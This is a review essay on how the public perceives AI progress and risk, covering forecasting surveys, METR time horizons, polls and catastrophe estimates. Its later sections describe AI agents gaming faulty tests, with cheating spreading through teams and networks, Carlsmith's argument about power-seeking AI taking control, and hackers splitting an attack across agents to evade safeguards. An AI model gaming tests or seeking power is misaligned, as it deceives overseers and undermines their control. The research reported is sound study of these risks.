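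People might also change their answers because they noticed what the teacher wanted. Researchers can guard against this by correcting mistakes that make a danger look too large as well as mistakes that make it look too small. They should also give a comparison group an equally persuasive text that doesn't correct the mistake, because people who only want to please would probably agree with any lesson.

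Differences in values are easier to see once people agree on the facts. Researchers can ask people to estimate separately how many deaths a technology causes in an ordinary year, how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill. If two people give the same answers and still disagree about whether to allow the technology, they must be weighing the outcomes differently or thinking of outcomes nobody asked about. Researchers can then keep the number of deaths fixed and change who dies, or whether the victims had a choice. To test the effect of trust, they can attribute the same figures to a laboratory the person already trusts.

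The resident with the solvent could learn about radon, see both estimates from a source she trusts, and hear that her choice would save one life instead of 20. If she then changes her mind, her first choice rested on a mistake. If she keeps her choice and can say why the solvent matters more to her, another lesson on probability is unlikely to help, though her neighbours may still outvote her.

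## Public forecasts of the speed of AI progress

Someone who expects AI to match human workers in 2060 has less reason to want safeguards now than someone who expects it in 2030. Such forecasts depend less on values than judgements of safety do, because events will eventually show which dates were right. If AI improves exponentially and laypeople underestimate exponential growth, their forecasts of its advances should be too late.

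### Feats that AI had already achieved

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a University of Utah doctoral dissertation, Meikle (2018) made this argument and tested it in six studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do twelve things, or whether they already could. Meikle judged that machines could already do four of them.

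| Feat | Year achieved, according to Meikle | Median answer | Share who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants placed each feat in the future. But not having heard that a program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year is different from misjudging a growth rate. The cancer example is also debatable. Meikle cites a television report that IBM's Watson picked the same treatments as doctors in 99 percent of cases, but choosing a treatment is a different skill from identifying a cancer.

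Meikle thought computers might already have done four other tasks, including writing programs comparable to those that people write. The participants' median answer for programs was 2030, and they were right that computers could not yet write them. Five years after the study, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete only programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

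The second study's results contradicted Meikle's hypothesis. He asked 388 laypeople questions that AI experts had answered some years before. One question was when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The laypeople's median answer was 2040, five years earlier than the experts' 2045. For a 90 percent chance, the laypeople's answer was 2055 and the experts' was 2075. Laypeople also expected a computer to pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation by 2030, ten years before the experts did.

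The comparison is rough, because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and might have given earlier dates by 2017, and only 21 experts answered the question about conversation. Still, laypeople's dates were not much later than the experts', which is evidence against a strong bias among laypeople.

A late forecast isn't necessarily wrong. In a pilot study, 100 people estimated when self-driving cars would cover 90 percent of the miles driven in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told Meikle it would probably not happen until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. In 2025 people still drove nearly all miles in the country themselves.

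In his third study, Meikle asked 455 people to imagine a deposit of one dollar that grew at one of six yearly rates, from 10 to 500 percent, and to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. Of those given the 10 percent rate, 61 percent guessed too low for year 20. At 50 percent, 98 percent did, and at higher rates nearly everyone did. A dollar that grows by 50 percent a year becomes about 11 million dollars in 40 years, but the median guess was about 135 dollars.

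Meikle also reports that the typical error over 20 years rose from 3.73 dollars at 10 percent growth to about a million dollars at 100 percent. This is weaker evidence than the rising share of low guesses, because errors in dollars grow with the correct answer. Someone who always guessed half the true figure would miss by 3.36 dollars at 10 percent growth and by about 524,000 dollars at 100 percent. The studies can't show whether people who misjudge compound interest also expect AI to arrive late, because different people answered the questions about money and the questions about AI.

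### Accepting a growth rate but not its consequences

People might also follow the growth correctly but refuse to believe the result. Meikle divided 802 people into two groups. One group chose how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how much more intelligent computers become each year. He then showed them what their answers implied for 50 years later. If someone answered that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50 percent a year, they read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

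On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement with what their own estimates implied averaged 4.29 when the question was about humans and 4.54 when it was about chimpanzees. The gap was wider, at 4.31 against 4.89, among the 318 people who chose growth of at least 50 percent a year. Meikle concluded that people reject the consequences of their own estimates when they don't want to be overtaken. "Reject" seems too strong, since 4.31 is slightly above the middle of the scale. The two groups also judged different numbers, because people picked their starting ratio and growth rate after learning which species the question was about.

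In the fifth study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with forecasts, such as one that computers will be capable of most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 when they came with a pleasant consequence, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 when they came with an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. A forecast with an added consequence can't be more probable than the forecast alone, so people had reason to agree less with both the pleasant and unpleasant versions, but their agreement fell noticeably only for the unpleasant ones. This looks like wishful thinking, unless they thought the pleasant consequences were almost certain to follow.

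The 909 participants in the last study also agreed more with pleasant consequences (4.09) than with unpleasant ones (3.48). Meikle had predicted that the gap would widen at faster growth rates, but found no significant widening. In one version of this study, the date did not match the growth rate. Participants read that computers would affect 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs in 2018 and that this number would rise by 50 percent a year, then judged whether computers would affect essentially all jobs by 2055. At that rate, the number would pass 125 million in 2038.

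In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, published in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024, Meikle and Bonner concluded from two experiments that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject unwelcome consequences even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. In the University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times, and gives the total as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much, so the example itself understates exponential growth.

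### A measure of what AI can do

Predicted dates for "human-level AI" are hard to compare because people mean different things by the term. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more precise measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to the model's chance of success. A horizon of eight hours refers to work that takes a person eight hours, though the model may finish it much faster.

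Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for its o1 (December 2024) and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. The doubling time since o1 would be almost five months if the horizon were 5 hours, and about two months if it were 66.

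The trend in METR's time horizons seems more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

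In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR had them design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

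### When AI will do a day's work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question asked when a model would achieve 80 percent success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

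The public's late date looks like exponential growth bias at first. But the panel also forecast the longest horizon, again at 80 percent success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the public's median forecast was 3 hours. (Horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter than those at 50 percent.)

From 20 April to the end of the year is about 0.7 years, so a rise of 1.5 hours in that time is a pace of about 2.15 hours a year. If the horizon kept rising in a straight line, it would go from 3 hours to 8 in

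(8 − 3) / 2.15 ≈ 2.3 years,

which is the spring of 2029. If it kept doubling every 0.7 years instead, it would need about 1.4 more doublings and reach 8 hours at the end of 2027. The table repeats the calculation for each group.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours if growth is exponential | 8 hours if growth is a straight line | Median date given for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
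| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |

Mistaking exponential growth for a straight line would delay the public's date for an 8-hour horizon by about 16 months, to 2029, but it can't explain the other eight years, to 2037. Progress would have to slow to less than a quarter of the pace the public expected for 2026 for the horizon to reach 8 hours that late. The experts' date is also later than a straight line implies.

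These are medians from two separate questions, so they may not describe any one person. In a public of three, for example, Ann might expect 2 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, Ben 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, and Cat 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2050. The medians would be 3 hours and 2037, but nobody gave both answers. Ann's answers are close to linear growth, which would reach 8 hours in 2035, and Ben's fit exponential growth. Only Cat's are hard to reconcile. Publishing how each person answered both questions would show how many people gave answers like Cat's.

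People who did give answers like Cat's may have had a reason, such as expecting AI to hit an obstacle between three-hour and eight-hour tasks. Others may not have understood an unfamiliar measure, or may not have wanted the later question to have an early answer. The medians don't distinguish between these explanations.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success. That was already more than the public had expected by the end of the year, and within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it passed 8 hours in about October 2026.

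The public also revised its views less than the other two groups did. In the summer of 2025, members of all three groups rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. When they rated it again in this round, the average had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07, to 7.25, among the public. People who don't follow AI news would probably change their minds slowly whether or not they understand exponential growth.

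### How questions shape the answers

In another survey, the public's forecasts were much closer to those of the experts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress by 2030 would best match a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances, and across the survey the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

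The scenarios may have produced some of this agreement. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Someone who thought AI would still fail at nearly all day-long jobs in 2030 had no scenario to choose. The slow scenario requires success on only half of these jobs, so it was a consistent choice even for someone who didn't expect 80 percent success until 2037.

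Yarrow Bouchard had already raised this objection to similar scenarios in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Bouchard put the chance of even the slow scenario below 1 in 1,000, partly because it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Bouchard also suspected that using this scenario as the baseline had raised people's answers. The software part of the scenario now looks less ambitious than the robots. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

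The blogger titotal took up a different problem with the panel's question, which Bouchard had also spotted. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. In fact the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when 2030 came. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her answer should be

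0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36,

or 36 percent, well above the probability she believes. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected its report, but defended asking about the panel because researchers can later score such answers. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of each scenario directly, which avoids this problem but not Bouchard's. Neither objection applies to the question about eight-hour tasks.

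AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Respondents gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. That 69-year gap is about ten times the seven-year gap between the public and the experts on eight-hour tasks.

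### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's measure may overstate what AI can do in a real workplace. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer has to be able to score the tasks, which rules out much work that needs judgement. The tasks also don't involve working with other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes or limit resources.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that at OpenAI, models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that at Google the equivalent figure is about 9 minutes. Estimates based on the benchmark are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that the best available models could complete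 tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Part may come from the 80 percent standard, which is hard to meet when some tasks are unclear. If 15 percent of requests are too vague or flawed for anyone to complete, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests, which gave the 16-minute result.

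The company's agents look much more capable at lower success rates. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring the training of a model to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs one. Naam replies that the length of task they could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

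Progress could also speed up. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. If AI does speed up AI research, this creates a reinforcing feedback loop, and even a perfect extension of the earlier exponential curve would underestimate progress.

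The panel's question was about METR's benchmark, and on that measure 2037 already looks far too late. The date might be more defensible for a layperson who was thinking of ordinary work. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would need almost five doublings to reach eight hours. It would reach eight hours in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, in the second half of 2029 if each took seven months, and in 2037, the public's date, if each took a little over two years.

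## Public judgements of AI harms

People can expect AI to advance slowly and still think it is advancing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

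Polls show that a majority of Americans is uneasy about AI, but they differ on the size of that majority and on how concern varies by party and age. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63 percent for February. This is similar to the figure in the later poll, but the two aren't directly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the later poll picked one of the three answers. Among people with an opinion, Pew's figure was 75 percent. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said "too fast", whereas YouGov (2026) found 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans. Young adults were more worried than older ones in the AP-NORC poll, but slightly less worried in YouGov's.

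### Which harms people expect

When asked about particular harms, Americans mostly name familiar ones. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports that 63 percent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 56 percent thought it hurts job creation. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. But many also worry about less familiar harms. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

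The most detailed comparison of the public with experts is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), later published in the journal *AI & Society*. In the study, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them German or Dutch, rated 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 (very unlikely, or not at all risky) to +100. The table shows some of the averages.

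| Within ten years | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Risky: experts | Risky: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| AI supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| AI flies planes by itself | 45 | 25 | −13 | 37 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
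| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

The public saw more risk than the experts did on average, but the experts were much more worried about AI that favours some groups over others, a harm that researchers have already documented. The public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI, while the experts leaned towards thinking they would not. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, though the experts held this view far more firmly.

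The risk ratings are hard to interpret. Both groups rated the end of humanity as less risky than misuse by criminals, and the experts rated it as less risky than AI in leadership positions at work (45). They can't have meant that extinction would do less harm. Low perceived likelihood may not explain the ratings either, because across all 71 statements the ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04 among experts and 0.15 among the public). The researchers say that responses to such short statements reflect feelings more than careful weighing. In both groups, the statements that seemed riskier also seemed less beneficial, as the affect heuristic predicts.

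### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that made this complaint and called such talk fearmongering. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the idea with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

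The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on worries about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But the third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could have been due to chance. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

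This is good evidence against the critics' claims about people's worries. It is weaker evidence about how much attention the press and government give each harm, because a respondent can give every harm a high rating, while newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited staff. The question about likelihood also covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have been right to give it a low rating.

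People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as the impact of present harms. This result needs more explanation than it has received, because taken literally it means that human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. People who gave job losses an 8 on a scale that stops at 10 may have had little room to rate extinction higher. Or people may not have pictured what an existential catastrophe would involve.

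Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

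The test ranked messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade people who heard nothing else. It measured what people found compelling, not whether they signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can greatly lower a theme's average. A single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to existential risk partly to exponential growth bias, arguing that people who can't follow the growth in a runaway AI scenario find it unrealistic and dismiss it. They also suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage less with dangers they haven't experienced. All three explanations are inferences from research on other subjects, since the message test didn't measure any of these tendencies. The researchers could have added a question about compound interest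 to check whether the people who underestimated growth also rejected the messages about extinction.

Another, simpler explanation is that many people can imagine what a government might do about jobs or children but may not see what a petition could do about extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *Terminator* when he talked to the Associated Press about AI, and added that he could do nothing to control it.

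### What a probability of catastrophe refers to

Researchers who warn of catastrophe often estimate its probability. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Five answers of 0, 1, 5, 25 and 50 percent would have the same median and mean. "Researchers think there is a 5 percent chance" therefore gives the middle answer from a group that disagrees widely.

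As with other events that happen only once, laypeople have no set of past cases from which to work out what the 5 percent is a percentage of. Like the journalist who asked what the other 5 percent of climate scientists thought, some readers might conclude that 1 researcher in 20 expects extinction, or that 1 person in 20 will die. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have asked readers how they interpret the number. Defining the number by a bet doesn't work well either, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings if humans went extinct.

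Estimates also differ in the event and the period they cover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of a catastrophe at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent. This estimate is narrower than the survey's question because it covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and in which AI systems with faulty objectives take power from humanity. A permanent loss of power counts even if nobody dies. It would therefore be wrong to report the original figure as a 5 percent chance of extinction, or as the total danger from AI, since it leaves out everything else that AI might cause.

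The period over which a risk is stated could change how people react. If the danger were the same every year from 2021 to 2070, a 5 percent chance over the whole period would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is easy to ignore. In the flood experiments, more people paid for protection when they read the chance of a loss over many years. This effect is untested for AI, and an even spread is unrealistic because the danger depends on when somebody builds powerful enough systems.

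### One chain or many routes

Carlsmith reaches the 5 percent by multiplying six probabilities. Shortened, the premises are:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
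4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The probability of each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the six probabilities can be multiplied. An average of about 61 percent per premise gives an overall figure of 5 percent (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), while an average of 68 percent gives about 10 percent. A change in each premise that few people could defend or dispute can therefore double the estimate, which Carlsmith calls highly unstable.

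The total probability also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. If a reader gives each of six steps 80 percent, they multiply to 26 percent. If someone splits each step in two and the reader still gives each one 80 percent, the total falls to 7 percent, although the argument is the same. The reader has overlooked that each half of a step should be more probable than the whole step. There is no single correct number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto a somewhat different list of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

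Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued instead that there are many ways to fail and that survival requires a long list of things to go right. Suppose survival takes five successes and a reader gives each one an 80 percent chance. The chance of survival is then 33 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent. If the same reader also gives an 80 percent chance to each of five steps towards catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. These answers cannot both be right, so at least some of the 80 percent estimates must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which ones.

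A third framing adds up separate routes. *Extinction of the human species* describes three that other researchers have proposed. People could use AI to wage more destructive wars, AI could speed up dangerous work in fields such as biology, or people could lose control of a system more capable than they are. If each route had a 5 percent chance and the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be

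1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

The combined risk would be lower if the routes to harm shared a cause, such as governments too weak to restrain anyone. Carlsmith's argument covers only the loss of control over AI, so someone could accept all six of his probabilities and still think the total risk from AI is much higher.

The experiments on combining chances suggest how laypeople would respond to each framing, though none of the AI studies described here tested this. Since people tend to overestimate chains of likely steps and underestimate sets of unlikely alternatives, they might put Carlsmith's premises, read as one story, above 5 percent and the three routes below 14 percent. Naming the routes might also raise their estimate, or lower it if the examples seemed far-fetched. A survey's figure for the chance of catastrophe may therefore depend a good deal on how the survey describes it. An experimenter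 could test this by giving three groups the same facts in three different forms and comparing their answers.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly using objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 attendees thought before and after the event.

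Attendees twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power. Their average answer rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change, because attendees chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the range of 40 to 60 percent into the next one up.

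The people who moved most were those who knew least about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers might have raised their answers because they heard good arguments for the first time, or because people with weak opinions agree with whoever spoke last. A talk of the same length arguing that the danger is small would help to tell these explanations apart. If it had lowered newcomers' answers by as much, the results would mainly suggest that newcomers are easy to persuade. The study had no such comparison, and no group that answered twice without hearing a talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees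 may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The fall in the experts' answers comes from two people.

Attendees also became more confident, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but people also grow more confident when they hear a persuasive argument that is wrong.

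The 70 percent figure doesn't represent public opinion, because these people chose to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

Nor is it a plain forecast. The question told people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded. Suppose an attendee puts the danger at 70 percent in that case and at 10 percent if governments step in, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is

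0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

A headline that reported her answer as a 70 percent chance of doom would be wrong by 30 percentage points, even though she had understood the question.

### Harms without a villain

Both worries in the CBS poll involve a culprit, either a model that harms people or a person who misuses one, but some harms from AI may have no culprit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which cheating spread among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction.

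Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, the agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier code, where an automatic check had marked any code that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

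These figures show why testing one agent at a time can be misleading. If 16 agents each have a 7 percent chance of cheating and act independently, the chance that at least one of them cheats is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69.

Once the check accepts that cheat and the others see it, most of them are likely to copy it. An inspector who had tested a single agent would have expected one cheat in a team of 16. (The first step is less certain than the second. In another experiment, with larger groups and nothing yet in the file, almost no agents cheated.)

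Blame is hard to assign when most of a team cheats. The first cheater broke a rule, but its teammates had the same instructions and could have refused. Whoever wrote the faulty test meant no harm. The instructions also mattered. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams who had not read that sentence and whose file was still empty, 4 cheated. Yet whoever wrote the sentence had only described how the system worked. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated.

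Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. In the smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the check had already accepted it.

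Cheating did not always spread. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating that starts with a planted cheater also spreads more like a rumour than like the strictest examples of an emergent process, because an observer could trace it back to its source.

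Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from real cases that safe agents often don't make a safe group. In one case, hackers got past safeguards by dividing an attack among several AI agents. The hackers caused this harm deliberately, but an inspector looking at only one agent would have had trouble tracing it to them.

We don't yet know whether laypeople misjudge such harms. Vaid's experiments tested agents, not the people who judge them. Research on flocks and traffic jams suggests that laypeople would look for a ringleader and feel safer once it was gone. To test this, a researcher could describe the network to laypeople, ask them to predict how many of the 256 agents would end up cheating, and then ask them to say what they would do about it. If most proposed to find and switch off the first cheater, that would be the first direct evidence that the habit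 of looking for a ringleader affects judgements of AI.

A similar gap concerns how fast a catastrophe would arrive. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable system, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse. Hoes and Gilardi cite this distinction in noting that present and existential risks need not exclude each other, but their survey, like most, asks about these risks separately.

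If smaller AI harms can build up into a catastrophe, which is Kasirzadeh's second kind, people who worry about misinformation and lost jobs but not about catastrophe may be noticing new harms (the flow) without following their accumulated total (the stock). Suppose AI tools add 500 hidden flaws a month to the software that runs a country's hospitals and power grid, and engineers fix 400. If better tools cut the new flaws to 450, the total will still grow by 50 a month. Someone who uses the correlation heuristic would assume that the total was falling too, and feel relieved. This too is inference, because participants in the experiments on accumulation judged carbon dioxide, money and department stores, not AI.

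### Biases that hide danger and biases that inflate it

In a 2008 essay on biases and global risks, Yudkowsky argued that the errors psychologists had found in the laboratory would distort how people think about human extinction. A danger usually seems more likely when people can easily recall examples of it, but nobody can remember a human extinction. People also respond weakly to scale. In one study he described, people offered about 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and about 88 dollars to save 200,000. The flat ratings of impact in Hoes and Gilardi's survey fit this pattern, though the survey can't show that the cause is the same.

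Bias can also inflate fear. The conjunction fallacy, which Yudkowsky also discusses, can make a detailed story of disaster seem more probable than a vague one. Films vividly show machines turning on people, though this has never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are, and they recommend using such stories to win support for regulation. Such a campaign might lead to good laws, but it would rely on the same error that made people overestimate tornadoes and murders.

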